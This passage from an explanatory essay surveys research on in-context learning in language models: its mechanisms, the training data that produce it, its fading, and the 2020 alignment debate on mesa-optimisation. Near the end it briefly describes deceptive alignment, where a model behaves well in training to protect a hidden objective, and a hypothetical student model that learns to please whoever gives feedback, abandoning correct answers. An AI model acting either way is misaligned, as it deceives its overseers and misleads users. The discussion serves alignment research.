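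Dherin and colleagues argue that this mechanism may help explain in-context learning. It gives a precise way to describe the effect of a prompt, and unlike the regression constructions, it applies to ordinary attention. But an equivalent change of weights is not necessarily learning, because a change to what goes into a multiplication can be rewritten as a change to the multiplier. With single numbers in place of matrices, suppose the weight is 2 and the context raises the output of attention from 3 to 5. The result is 2 × 5 = 10, and a weight of 10/3 would have given the same result from the original 3.

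For the same reason, the equation holds even for an untrained network with random weights. A learning algorithm should use the examples to reduce errors, but errors don't appear in the derivation. The update also depends on the question, because $a$ does. "Peru:" and "Kenya:" would generally need different weight changes after the same demonstrations, whereas fine-tuning uses the same new weights for every question.

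Evidence of learning would have to come from how the update changes as the model reads. The comparison with training would be much stronger if each new demonstration changed the update in a way that lowered the error on similar questions. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* shows how to calculate these updates in more realistic transformers, but leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work.

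## Which training data, and how much training, produce in-context learning?

The regression networks had to learn from the prompt because nearly every prompt had new coefficients. A language model can often use information stored in its weights instead, such as the capital of Peru. But it can predict the hero's name in an unpublished novel only from the earlier pages. Training reinforces whichever method lowers the loss, so how much a model relies on its context depends on the data and the length of training.

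*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) includes a simple case. Suppose there are two possible labels, and each label in the data has a probability $p$ of being wrong. A network that has stored the right label will miss the given one with probability $p$. A network that copies the label of a single earlier example will miss it with probability

$$2p(1-p),$$

because either label may be the wrong one. If $p$ is 10 per cent, copying fails 18 per cent of the time and storing only 10 per cent. But storing a label takes many encounters with the item, and until then copying is much better than guessing. If most items are rare, the network may never reach the point where storing wins.

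### Handwritten characters

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) used a task that a network could solve either by memorising labels or by copying them from the context. The task used about 1,600 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Each training sequence showed eight drawings with their labels, then a ninth drawing for the network to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise it. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could copy its label instead. A second character also appeared three times, so that giving the most common label would not work. Ordinary text is similarly bursty. A rare surname may be absent from thousands of pages and then occur ten times on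 one.

Chan and colleagues tested in-context learning with two characters that were not in the training data, assigning them the labels 0 and 1 at random in each sequence. They tested storage by asking for the label of a character from the training data that appeared nowhere else in the sequence.

A larger share of bursty sequences made the networks better at the first test and worse at the second. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, as did raising it to 12,800 by rotating and mirroring the drawings. In-context learning needed both burstiness and many characters. It also became stronger when each character had several possible labels but kept only one within a sequence, as an ambiguous word usually keeps one meaning within a text. More surprisingly, it became stronger when the drawings of each character varied more, which made the task harder but hindered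 memorising more than copying.

In these experiments the networks did one or the other, whereas large language models clearly do both. Chan and colleagues got both by making some characters much more common than others, according to Zipf's law:

$$p(x) \propto \frac{1}{x^{\alpha}}.$$

Here $x$ is a character's rank, with 1 for the most common, and $\alpha$ sets how uneven the frequencies are. When $\alpha$ was 0, all characters were equally common and the network stored almost nothing. When $\alpha$ was high, it stored the common characters but lost in-context learning. When $\alpha$ was 1, it stored the labels of the ten most common characters and could still learn new ones from context. Under the formula, those ten make up about 29 per cent of the data, while a character halfway down the ranking appears about once in 64,000 examples. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow an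 exponent of roughly 1, though the best value for a network may depend on how it is trained.

The architecture mattered too. Recurrent networks of the same size, including long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), never beat chance on the unseen characters. Hochreiter and colleagues had trained LSTMs to learn functions from examples, but on data where the networks could succeed only by doing so.

Chan and colleagues took the networks' success on unseen characters as evidence that in-context learning can go beyond drawing on examples from training. It does show that, but the networks had been trained on the same task throughout, finding a matching character and repeating its label.

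### The number of training tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) asked how many tasks a network must see before it can handle others. They trained transformers on regression with eight coefficients and up to 16 noisy examples per prompt. They fixed a pool of tasks in advance and drew every training prompt from it, whereas Garg and colleagues kept drawing new functions.

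The advantage of this set-up is that the best possible predictor is known. For prompts from the pool, it is a weighted average of the pool's coefficients,

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\, w^{(i)}}{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}},$$

where $w^{(i)}$ holds the coefficients of task $i$, $E_i$ is the total squared error that task $i$ would make on the examples so far, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, here 0.25. A task with a total squared error of 1 gets about 55 times the weight of a task with 3. This is Xie and colleagues' Bayesian account applied to regression, and it does badly on tasks outside the pool. For coefficients drawn afresh from the same bell-shaped distribution as the pool, the best predictor is ridge regression.

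With up to about 64 tasks in the pool, the transformer behaved like the weighted average, doing very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. When the pool had fewer than about 16,000 tasks, more training on the same pool pushed the transformer back towards the weighted average. The effect reversed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Above that point, more training brought it closer to ridge regression, so it got better at tasks it had never seen.

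The weighted average would have given a lower training loss, so the network handled new tasks well because it had not fully minimised that loss. Raventós and colleagues concluded that Bayesian inference over the training tasks can't fully explain in-context learning.

The threshold grew only modestly with the size of the problem, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. It rose to about 32,000 tasks with 16 coefficients and 65,000 with 32. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, lowered the threshold. Making a small network wider or deeper raised it, presumably because a bigger network can memorise more tasks.

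These figures are hard to apply to language, because nobody knows how to count the tasks in a collection of web pages, and every new task here was another set of eight coefficients. Raventós and colleagues do draw the practical conclusion that more data without more variety can make in-context learning worse.

### Parallel phrases in text

Web pages contain many loosely repeated patterns, though few lists of inputs and answers. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, give the example of a medical text that has "mortality rates again in 2015" and, a little later, "Infant mortality in 2013". The first phrase helps predict that the second will end in a year. They call such a pair a parallel structure.

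To find these pairs automatically, they trained a small GPT-2 model for one gradient step on an earlier phrase and measured how much this helped with a later one:

$$\text{strength} = \log p(x \mid c;\, w') - \log p(x \mid c;\, w).$$

Here $x$ is the last token of the later phrase, $c$ is the text just before it, and $w$ and $w'$ are the weights before and after the step. The researchers replaced $x$ with a random token in the strongest pairs. They then continued training four GPT-2 models on the altered text, and trained others on text with the same number of random replacements in random places.

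On nine simple tasks, such as changing the tense of a verb or copying the last word, damaging the parallel structures removed 51.1 per cent of the models' advantage over guessing, while damage in random places removed 1.5 per cent. The models could still learn the tasks about equally well by fine-tuning, so they had mainly lost the ability to learn them from a prompt. Exact repetition explained only part of the loss, which was still 37.9 per cent when Chen and colleagues left repeated phrases intact and damaged the other parallel structures. This fits Şahin and colleagues' finding that few-shot learning can develop with little training on copying.

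The largest model, with 1.6 billion weights, lost a smaller share of its average score (from 38.7 to 24.0) than the 345-million-weight model did (from 34.8 to 16.7). A more serious reservation is that the models could already learn in context when the experiment began. Putting a random word exactly where a pattern should continue trains a model not to rely on patterns, and Chen and colleagues chose this method partly because it makes models unlearn. The experiment therefore shows that parallel structures sustain in-context learning, but showing that they produce it would require training a model from scratch without them.

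### DNA

Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested whether in-context learning requires human language in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*. They compared Evo2, a family of models trained to predict the next letter of DNA, with the Qwen3 language models. The largest models in the two families had used similar amounts of computation.

Breslow and colleagues needed tasks that could be written in the four letters of DNA, so they wrote 100 rules that each turn one string of eight bits into another, for example by reversing it or flipping every bit. They replaced 0 and 1 with two random DNA letters for Evo2 and with two random digits for Qwen3. Each prompt gave between 1 and 128 solved examples, then a new string to transform.

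In both the Evo2 and Qwen3 families, each doubling of the number of examples raised accuracy by roughly the same amount. With 128 examples, the two larger Evo2 models got more than 40 per cent right and the largest Qwen3 model got nearly 35 per cent. A baseline that always gave the most common output in the prompt did not improve with more examples.

When the prompt contains 128 of the 256 possible strings, about four of them will differ from a new string by one bit. Copying the answer for one of these would often work if the rule depends on only one or two bits. It would fail if the rule is to repeat the input or flip every bit, but Evo2's largest model got each of those rules right in five of eight trials (62.5 per cent). With so few trials, these figures are rough.

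Breslow and colleagues' results show that in-context learning doesn't require training on human language. It doesn't require a pure transformer either, since Evo2 mixes attention with another type of layer. The results are consistent with Chan and colleagues' explanation, because genomes are also full of repeats and recurring patterns. Breslow and colleagues don't claim that Evo2 is better than Qwen3 at in-context learning. Qwen3 can easily learn to repeat its input when the prompt uses arrows and line breaks, and long runs of two symbols are much more like DNA than like text.

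### When the ability fades

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with up to 50 million steps, using only bursty sequences. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then slowly disappeared, while the training loss kept falling. Although the networks could have solved every training sequence by copying from the context, they came to rely on labels stored in their weights.

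Deeper networks lost in-context learning at about the same rate. Wider ones lost it more slowly, perhaps because the two strategies competed less for space. Training on more characters slowed the decline, and a Zipf exponent of 1 delayed it, but an exponent of 2 prevented in-context learning from appearing at all. A moderate penalty on large weights worked best, and seemed to stop the decline for as long as Singh and colleagues trained the networks.

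Two years later, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, looked inside a two-layer network and found that, once fully trained, it took the possible labels from the context and used its weights to choose among them. Suppose character A had label 24 in training and B had 25, and a test sequence swaps them. Asked about A, a network that learns from the context answers 25. The fully trained network answered 24, but it could do this only if 24 appeared somewhere in the sequence.

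This hybrid strategy used nearly the same second layer as in-context learning. Most of the change was in the first layer, whose heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. The two strategies competed for the first layer, but they also helped each other. When the researchers reshuffled the labels in every sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, learning stalled for a long time. When they gave the network the second layer of one that had finished training on the ordinary data, it learned quickly. So in-context learning developed more easily when it was not the only option.

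In-context learning also persisted, in both the small network and a 12-layer one, when the training data was changed so that the matching example in the context was the identical drawing instead of a different drawing of the same character. Exact matches make copying easier but don't help with storage. This agrees with *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, which predicts fading when copying is eventually less accurate than storing, and describes experiments where fading may not happen at all. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) gives a similar explanation for fading in another artificial task, where a solution that is learned slowly but fits the training set better gradually takes over.

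In-context learning also faded in Raventós and colleagues' networks when the pool of training tasks was small. The networks approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, explain this as underfitting followed by memorisation. They studied kernel regression, which combines a fixed set of features, whereas a neural network can develop new ones. With little data, kernel regression predicts from the average training task. With more, it learns a term that works for tasks in general and is, up to a constant, the prediction after one gradient step from zero. With far more, it adds complicated terms that pull its predictions towards the training tasks.

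On this account, the number of tasks matters mainly because a large random pool looks more like the full bell-shaped distribution. Turnbull and Simon tested this on transformers by varying the pool's shape while keeping it at 256 tasks. Bringing one measure of the shape closer to that of the full distribution delayed memorisation, and matching it exactly prevented it for the whole run. In a simpler network, four carefully placed tasks, each with three coefficients, were enough for near-perfect results on new tasks.

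Raventós and colleagues doubted that underfitting was the full explanation, because training a small model four times as long did not move the threshold. But if memorisation starts very late for large pools, that may not have been long enough to see it.

### Fading in full-scale language models

In 2023, Singh and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet documented in-context learning fading in large language models. The evidence since then points to a plateau more than a decline. *ICLEval* (2024) found that in-context learning in Baichuan2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, barely improved after 220 billion tokens, while the model's factual knowledge kept growing. Gao and Gao tested copies of OLMo-2 7B saved during training on matching a new sentence to labelled sentences of the same type. The model could do this by 630 billion tokens and still could at 3.9 trillion. Its preference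 for the right label was slightly weaker by then, but Gao and Gao used only about thirty prompts.

Yang and colleagues followed sixteen series of saved models on their invented languages and found some reversals. In SmolLM3, the nearest example later regained some of its influence, though the model could still do the task at the end of training. OLMo-2 13B briefly went back to relying on the nearest example.

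One likely reason is that text has so many rare items. In the 2025 experiment, the changeover took about 20 million sequences, and by then the network had had to label each character roughly 1,600 times. Most surnames and invented terms never come up that often. Developers also commonly use weight decay. In-context learning could still fade on particular tasks, especially in small models trained on the same text many times.

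### Sudden or gradual gains with size

In the GPT-3 results, accuracy grew gradually with model size on some tasks and abruptly on others. Accuracy at recovering words with inserted symbols rose with each increase in size, while accuracy on three-digit addition jumped from 8.4 to 80.4 per cent between the two largest models.

Some of that jump comes from counting only perfect answers. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right independently with probability $q$, it gets the whole answer right with probability $q^3$, so a rise in $q$ from 0.44 to 0.93 would produce the jump. That is still a big improvement, but it looks less like an ability appearing suddenly. No model between those two sizes was tested. Similarly, with Gao and Gao's flipped labels, steady growth in the demonstrations' influence can suddenly change which answer a model ranks first.

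In the DNA study, Qwen3's accuracy rose fairly steadily over five sizes. Evo2 improved sharply between one and seven billion weights and hardly at all between seven and 40 billion. Its smallest model trained on less than half as much data as the middle one, so size may not be the only cause. This jump between model sizes differs from the abrupt formation of induction heads, which happens during the training of a single model.

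Sheng Lu and colleagues made the broader claim in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2023) that "emergent abilities", which large models have and small ones lack, come from in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. They pointed out that the usual tests of these abilities put examples in the prompt. They based their conclusion on more than a thousand experiments, including tests without examples on models with no instruction training. They argued that instruction training helps a model use in-context learning without being shown examples.

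They are probably right that few-shot tests measure both a model's skill at a task and its skill at using a prompt. But removing the examples doesn't cleanly separate the two, because a large model may have the ability and still fail to identify the task from the question alone, as with GPT-3's Romanian. Their experiments also covered GPT-3-era models, so they don't show how later models acquired abilities through training on mathematics and programming.

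## Was this learning targeted by training?

A model that could use the parallel phrases and rare surnames in GPT-3's web pages got a lower loss, although nobody chose the pages for those features. Whether training targeted in-context learning depends on what "targeted" means. It could mean that the ability lowers the loss, that the designers intended it, that the training data contained the particular task, or that somebody specified the procedure.

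GPT-3's training loss rewarded in-context learning, and OpenAI hoped for it. The training data covered some of the tasks that people later put in prompts but not others, and nobody specified how the model should learn from its context. The Stanford AI Lab's remark that GPT-3 "isn't trained to learn from examples" is true if it means that OpenAI designed no training exercises for this, but not if it means that learning from context did nothing to lower the loss.

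### What the loss rewards

Suppose every training document is a record of 100 flips of a single coin. Half the documents come from a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and half from one that lands heads 10 per cent of the time, and no document is labelled with its coin.

Half the flips in the whole collection are heads, so a predictor that ignores the earlier flips can do no better than give heads a probability of 0.5 every time. Its loss is then 1 bit per flip (using base-2 logarithms), or 100 bits per document. More training doesn't reduce this loss, because the weights can't store which coin a future document will use.

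A predictor that knew the coin would pay, on average,

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$$

bits per flip. A predictor that has to infer the coin can do almost as well by averaging the two coins' predictions, with each coin weighted by its probability given the flips so far. The probability it gives to a whole document $x$ is then

$$p(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_{90}(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_{10}(x) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_{\text{true}}(x),$$

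where $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability under the coin that really produced the document. Halving a probability adds 1 bit to the loss, so not knowing the coin costs at most 1 bit per document. For 100 flips, the average total is about 48 bits instead of 100.

Nearly all of the extra bit comes from the first few flips. After one head, for example, the probability that the coin is the first one is 0.9, so the predictor gives another head a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

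| Flip | Average loss (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.50 |
| Much later | 0.47 |

The same reasoning applies to any mixture of tasks. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, write $\xi$ for the best possible predictor that doesn't know the task in advance, which for the coins is the average above. A network $\pi_\theta$ then has an expected excess loss of

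$$\mathbb{E}[-\log \pi_\theta(x)] - \mathbb{E}[-\log \xi(x)] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \ge 0.$$

The term on the right measures how far the network's probabilities differ from the ideal ones, and it is zero only if they agree. To reach the lowest loss, the network has to adapt to each document as the ideal predictor does. Ortega, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind set out this theory in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019), a year before GPT-3, so the effect was predictable in principle. It was much harder to predict how close a real model would come to the ideal. Genewein and colleagues list limited data, limited networks, imperfect training and unfamiliar prompts as reasons why a model may fall short, and GPT-3-era models' sensitivity to the order of examples shows that they fell short.

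The loss also rewards only the kind of adaptation that suits the training mixture. Genewein and colleagues trained small networks on coins of every possible bias, all equally likely, and then looked for a prefix that would adapt them to a narrower set of coins. A prefix of six tuned vectors made the predictions optimal for a single coin with 20 per cent heads. No prefix could do this for an equal mixture of 20 per cent and 80 per cent coins, although changing the weights could. Any run of flips that narrows down the bias narrows it to one value, and the networks had no way to represent "one of these two" through a prefix alone.

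### Loss by position in real text

In the coin example, the loss falls from one position to the next because there is more evidence to predict from. The loss also falls with position in real text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) measured the loss at each position in a window of 1,024 tokens. It fell roughly as a power law, so each doubling of the position lowered it by about the same proportion. Larger models did better at every position except the first, where there is no earlier text to use.

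Models learned short-range patterns first and learned to use more distant text only later in training. Training on long windows slightly reduces accuracy at the start of a text but improves it by more later in the text. Even fairly small models trained on eight-token windows beat the largest models trained on 1,024-token windows on the very earliest tokens, because they could devote their whole capacity to those tokens.

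Kaplan and colleagues weren't sure whether the power law came from language or from the networks. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) points to the data. The loss also fell in this way from frame to frame in videos, but not from pixel to pixel in images, where it was highest for the first pixels and near the centre. More recently, *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that the uncertainty about the next token, given the $n$ tokens before it, falls towards a floor:

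$$H_n \approx H_\infty + c\,n^{-\gamma}.$$

This uncertainty is a property of the text, and it limits how well any model can predict. A model can approach the limit only by using the context.

The loss can fall without few-shot learning. A name that has occurred once is likely to occur again, so a model can lower its loss by repeating it. Şahin and colleagues found that a model's gain from later positions could shrink while its few-shot abilities grew. Any use of context that helps to predict ordinary text lowers the loss, and working out a task from a list of examples is a rather unusual one.

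### What OpenAI intended

OpenAI wanted GPT-3 to learn in context. Brown and colleagues describe the earlier results with GPT-2 as promising but far behind fine-tuning. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, GPT-2 had scored 55, more than 35 points below the best system. But language models had grown from 100 million to 17 billion weights in a few years, and each increase had brought improvements. Since in-context learning depends on storing many skills in the weights, Brown and colleagues thought it might improve just as strongly with size. They trained GPT-3 to test this.

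The results mostly supported them. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, few-shot accuracy rose faster with model size than zero-shot accuracy. On CoQA, however, GPT-3 scored 85.0 with examples in the prompt and 81.5 without any, so most of its improvement over GPT-2 did not come from the examples.

OpenAI didn't change the loss to favour in-context learning or arrange the training text as sets of solved problems. Gradient descent works only from the loss and the data, so the designers' hopes could affect the weights only through choices such as the model's size and the variety of its data. Brown and colleagues cited earlier research on learning to learn by Hochreiter and colleagues, and described GPT-3 as also learning from a broad distribution of tasks, "in this case implicit in the pre-training data".

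### Particular tasks and procedures

Whether training covered a task depends on how one describes the task. GPT-3's training text surely included lists of countries with their capitals, so the capitals prompt resembles its training text. The word "Gigamuru" was new, but the training text must have contained many definitions of words followed by sentences using them. A given record of 100 coin flips almost certainly did not occur in training, even though training covered both coins thoroughly. A text can therefore present a new task that still belongs to a family pretraining has prepared the model for.

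For this reason, Russin, McGrath and colleagues (2024) describe pretraining as a kind of meta-learning in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, a survey for philosophers and cognitive scientists. They argue that it can teach networks to combine familiar parts in new ways. If so, it matters less whether the exact task occurred in training. Brown and colleagues chose some of their tests as "unlikely to be directly contained in the training set", but the training set could still have contained similar tasks.

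Nobody specified the procedure for learning from context. A network could predict the coin flips by keeping a running count of heads minus tails, by updating a probability for each coin, or, if the documents were short, by memorising the right answer for every possible opening sequence. All three methods give the same predictions and therefore the same loss. OpenAI specified layers and attention, which let one position draw on earlier ones, but gradient descent found the weights that make some attention heads continue repeated sequences and others pass on a description of the task. Likewise, nobody wrote gradient descent into the toy networks that turned out to perform something like it on the examples in their prompts.

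A low loss therefore gives little information about the procedure that produced it. This matters to AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If training can produce a learning procedure that nobody specified, that procedure might also have a goal nobody intended.

### Agents that learned with frozen weights

In 2020, alignment researchers debating this question referred to older experiments on reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a program acts and the rewards it receives determine how its weights change. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues used this method to train recurrent networks on families of related problems.

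In the simplest experiment, each episode had two new slot machines whose chances of paying out were random numbers between 0 and 1. A long short-term memory network with 48 units played 100 rounds per episode. In each round it received its previous choice, the reward from that choice and the round number. The training program adjusted the weights over 20,000 episodes to increase the total reward, and reset the network's memory before each episode. Wang and colleagues then froze the weights and ran 300 more episodes with new machines.

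The network's regret was lower than that of two standard methods, the upper confidence bound algorithm and Thompson sampling, but higher than that of Gittins indices, the optimal method for this problem. Without the reward as an input, the network did no better than chance. These results are averages of the best five of 100 training configurations, so a typical configuration presumably did worse. Still, since the weights were frozen and the machines were new, the network must have learned during each episode which machine paid better.

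Duan, Schulman and Chen (2016) used nearly the same design in *RL²*. They trained the weights slowly with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and the activations held the state of a second, fast algorithm. On small problems, the fast algorithm performed nearly as well as human-designed algorithms with proven performance guarantees. Duan and colleagues also applied the method to a navigation task based on images.

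In both papers, the researchers aimed to produce an inner learner. Wang and colleagues wanted the network to implement "its own, free-standing RL procedure", and they chose the inputs and the sequence of problems for that purpose. They left only the procedure unspecified, and stressed that it could differ greatly from the algorithm that trained the weights.

### The debate of 2020

A 2020 Alignment Forum post, *matt botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, drew attention to this work, which Botvinick had co-written with Wang and others. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI risk, found it "crazy" that learning continued after the weights were frozen, and took it as evidence that mesa-optimisation would be likely and hard to avoid. Gwern replied that the same thing happened in GPT-3 and in Dactyl, a robot hand trained by OpenAI.

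Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They wrote that the networks of Wang and Duan seemed closer to mesa-optimisers than anything else in machine learning, but they attributed the claim of inner learning to those researchers.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, thought the result was getting undue attention. In a comment on the post, he called it "extremely basic RL theory". An agent that can't see which slot machine pays best has to base its choices on what has happened so far, so a good policy will try both machines and then favour the better one. Shah compared this to a program that plays the video game Pong and checks where the ball is before moving its paddle. In his view, this ordinary dependence on observations sounds remarkable because people call the rules for playing slot machines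 "learning algorithms".

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, asked why training would produce a second learner inside the network when there was already a learning algorithm outside it. He suggested that the outer algorithm might learn too slowly or receive rewards too rarely. Evan Hubinger, first author of the 2019 paper, added a more general reason. The training program can change the weights only after the agent has acted and received its reward, so if acting well requires learning during the episode, the network itself has to do that learning.

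One participant objected that a training program can update the weights after every observation. The updates could then carry what the agent learned from one step to the next, so the network itself would only have to adapt within a step, which hardly seemed to the participant worth calling learning. Hubinger gave language modelling as a counterexample. To predict what a person will write next, a model has to work out from the prompt what the person is trying to do. The participant accepted this as learning in the everyday sense, but not as proof of a reinforcement learning algorithm inside the network.

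Hubinger's argument is stronger for GPT-3 than for agents in general. In pretraining, the weights are updated only after the network has made its predictions for a whole batch of text. In the coin example, the weights therefore can't change between the third flip and the prediction of the fourth, and the next document may use the other coin. To get a low loss, the network has to adapt through its activations. This agrees with Shah's point that such adaptation is unsurprising, but neither Hubinger nor Shah established what procedure the network uses.

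GPT-3 also lacks the recurrent memory that Wang and colleagues' agents had. Gwern argued that this makes little difference, because a recurrent network's memory is only a compressed version of its history, and a transformer can read the history directly. Another participant replied that a recurrent network controls what goes into its memory, whereas GPT-3 doesn't control its prompt. That difference is smaller when a model writes long notes or reasoning and reads them back.

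### Locating a task and learning on the fly

Demski placed models on a spectrum from learning a task to learning to learn, and illustrated it with weather prediction. If rain always lasts exactly two days, a predictor can store this fact. If rain becomes more likely the longer it has lasted, each rainy day in the record strengthens the prediction of another, which begins to look like learning from examples. If the patterns themselves keep changing, with alternating days in some periods and long streaks in others, a good predictor has to handle so many patterns that it resembles a general learning algorithm, even though no one added a learner to it.

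Demski considered nostalgebraist's view that GPT-3 might only be locating a task it already knew. He was unsure where GPT-3 fell on the spectrum between a very good model of the training text and a general learner, but thought the two were meaningfully different. One commenter leaned towards seeing only a difference of degree, like that between warm and hot water. Later experiments fit a spectrum fairly well, since the same model can both recognise a translation task and learn a new pairing of labels.

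Demski thought a model's place on the spectrum mattered for safety. A model that only locates tasks is constrained by its training data, because its behaviour will resemble something in that data. A model that learns on the fly has more freedom to behave in unanticipated ways, and so more potential to competently pursue a goal nobody intended. Demski expected future systems to do more learning on the fly and came to see unintended goals as considerably more likely. After Shah's criticism, Demski agreed that Wang and colleagues' paper was only a little evidence for this.

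The argument about freedom seems right about what a model could do, but it doesn't show that the model has an aim of its own. A model that can learn an unfamiliar task from its prompt can do more things its designers didn't foresee, including harmful things that someone requests in the prompt.

### What mesa-optimisation would need

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it represents explicitly. A trained network that does this is a mesa-optimiser, and the objective it uses is its mesa-objective. The base objective is the one that training used to select the network. Whether a network is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, so it can't be determined from its behaviour alone. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a design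 that would do so, but the cap itself does no searching.

The coin predictor adapts as fast as any predictor can, even though it may contain only a count of heads minus tails. In the discussion of Wang and colleagues' agents, Nevan Wichers similarly argued that a policy would improve during an episode without weighing up possible actions if it usually picked whatever had recently given the most reward and sometimes picked at random.

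A model that fails in an unfamiliar setting doesn't necessarily have a different goal. Given a long record of flips from a fair coin, the coin predictor will usually assign nearly all the probability to one of the two coins it was trained on. Its average loss will then be about 1.7 bits per flip, compared with 1 bit for a predictor that ignored the context. The predictor still has the same goal, but its way of learning doesn't suit the new data.

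Hubinger and colleagues describe a more worrying kind of failure, in which an agent's abilities carry over to a new environment but the intended goal doesn't. In their example, an agent trains in mazes where it earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might still go to the doors, or it might go just as skilfully to the red objects. They call the second outcome pseudo-alignment, because the mesa-objective matched the base objective only in training.

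Even this would not quite prove that the agent is an optimiser, because a simple habit of approaching red things could look the same. For better evidence, researchers would need to find the options being compared and their scores inside the network, then change a score and see whether the choice changes. They would also need to show that the same objective governs the agent's choices across many contexts, including some where pursuing it would have lowered the reward in training. GPT-3's few-shot results can't provide any of this evidence.

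The toy networks that fit a small inner model to each sequence are optimisers in a fairly clear sense, because researchers could identify the error they reduce. But their objective is so close to the training objective that there is no sign of a goal that diverges from it.

Language models may also do something like a search when they look ahead. To choose between "a" and "an", a model has to partly predict the word that follows. In a separate discussion of GPT-3, one participant suggested that the model considers several directions a text might take and picks the most likely. Another thought this could be a set of text-specific habits, and that the important question was whether the same ability would work for planning in other areas. A model can compare continuations by likelihood without preferring that any of them come true.

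The most troubling possibility Hubinger and colleagues discuss is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only to protect a different objective. The model must have an objective that extends beyond the next weight update, know that training is selecting for something, and expect the threat of modification to end. In-context learning doesn't provide a lasting objective, but it could provide some of the knowledge. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a capable model could work out its situation from information it encounters while running.

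### Training for in-context learning directly

Soon after GPT-3, researchers began to train language models specifically to learn from their prompts. For each training example, *MetaICL* (2021) puts several solved problems from one task in the prompt, for instance 16, and trains the model to answer another from the same task. It trains the model on a large collection of tasks and tests it on different ones. Without any written instructions, the resulting model did better than a comparable one that had instructions but no examples, and adding instructions improved it further.

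Unlike GPT-3's training, the training in *MetaICL* was designed to produce in-context learning. Every training example included demonstrations, and the loss rewarded learning from them. The training did not specify how the model should do this, and the test tasks were deliberately kept out of it. Instruction tuning, as in Google's FLAN, similarly trains models to use written descriptions of tasks.

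More recent work applies the design of Wang and Duan to language models, often with feedback in words. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) trains a "student" model through conversations with a "teacher" model:

1. The teacher presents a problem in mathematics or programming. It also has private information, either the solution or the output of a program that checks answers.
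2. The student attempts the problem and the teacher comments, for up to a fixed number of turns.
3. The student earns a reward if it produces a valid solution during the conversation.
4. The training program changes the student's weights to make successful conversations more likely, and leaves the teacher as it was.

The student can benefit from a comment only through its context, because its weights stay the same during a conversation. The outer loop therefore directly rewards learning from feedback. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses a similar method and calls it RL²F, after Duan and colleagues' RL². In its training, feedback appears only after an attempt fails the check, so the model can also infer from the presence of a comment that it hasn't yet succeeded. The paper describes the language model as running one reinforcement learning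 algorithm in its context while another trains its weights.

Other researchers are using this kind of training to improve exploration. According to *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), even leading models often explore inconsistently without targeted training, which matches many of the slot-machine results. The paper reports that training models across several episodes led to substantial gains on a range of tasks that weren't part of the training. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) applies meta-reinforcement learning to the same problem.

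Developers plainly did target in-context learning in models whose training reward depends on the outcome of a whole conversation. That reward makes their training more like that of Wang and colleagues' agents than GPT-3's was.

That makes the red-door problem easier to imagine. In the student's training, following the teacher's suggestions will usually solve the problem, since the teacher has the solution or the results of a check. The two goals conflict when a user gives confident but mistaken feedback. A student that had learned to solve problems would keep its correct answer, while one that had learned to satisfy whoever is commenting would change it, and both could have earned the same reward in training. Researchers could distinguish the two by giving deliberately wrong feedback, but they would still have to look inside the model to find out whether it was searching for ways to achieve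 an objective or following a habit.

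## Can what is learned in a conversation be made to last?

Suppose a user tells a model that their company's Lima office closes at three on Fridays, a private fact that pretraining can't have supplied. The model computes keys and values for the sentence in every layer. When the user later asks about a meeting at four on Friday, attention uses these keys and values to help produce a warning that the office will be shut. The model's weights don't change. After the chat ends, the software discards the keys and values. If the user asks the same question in a new session the next day, the prompt doesn't contain the sentence, so any answer will be a guess.

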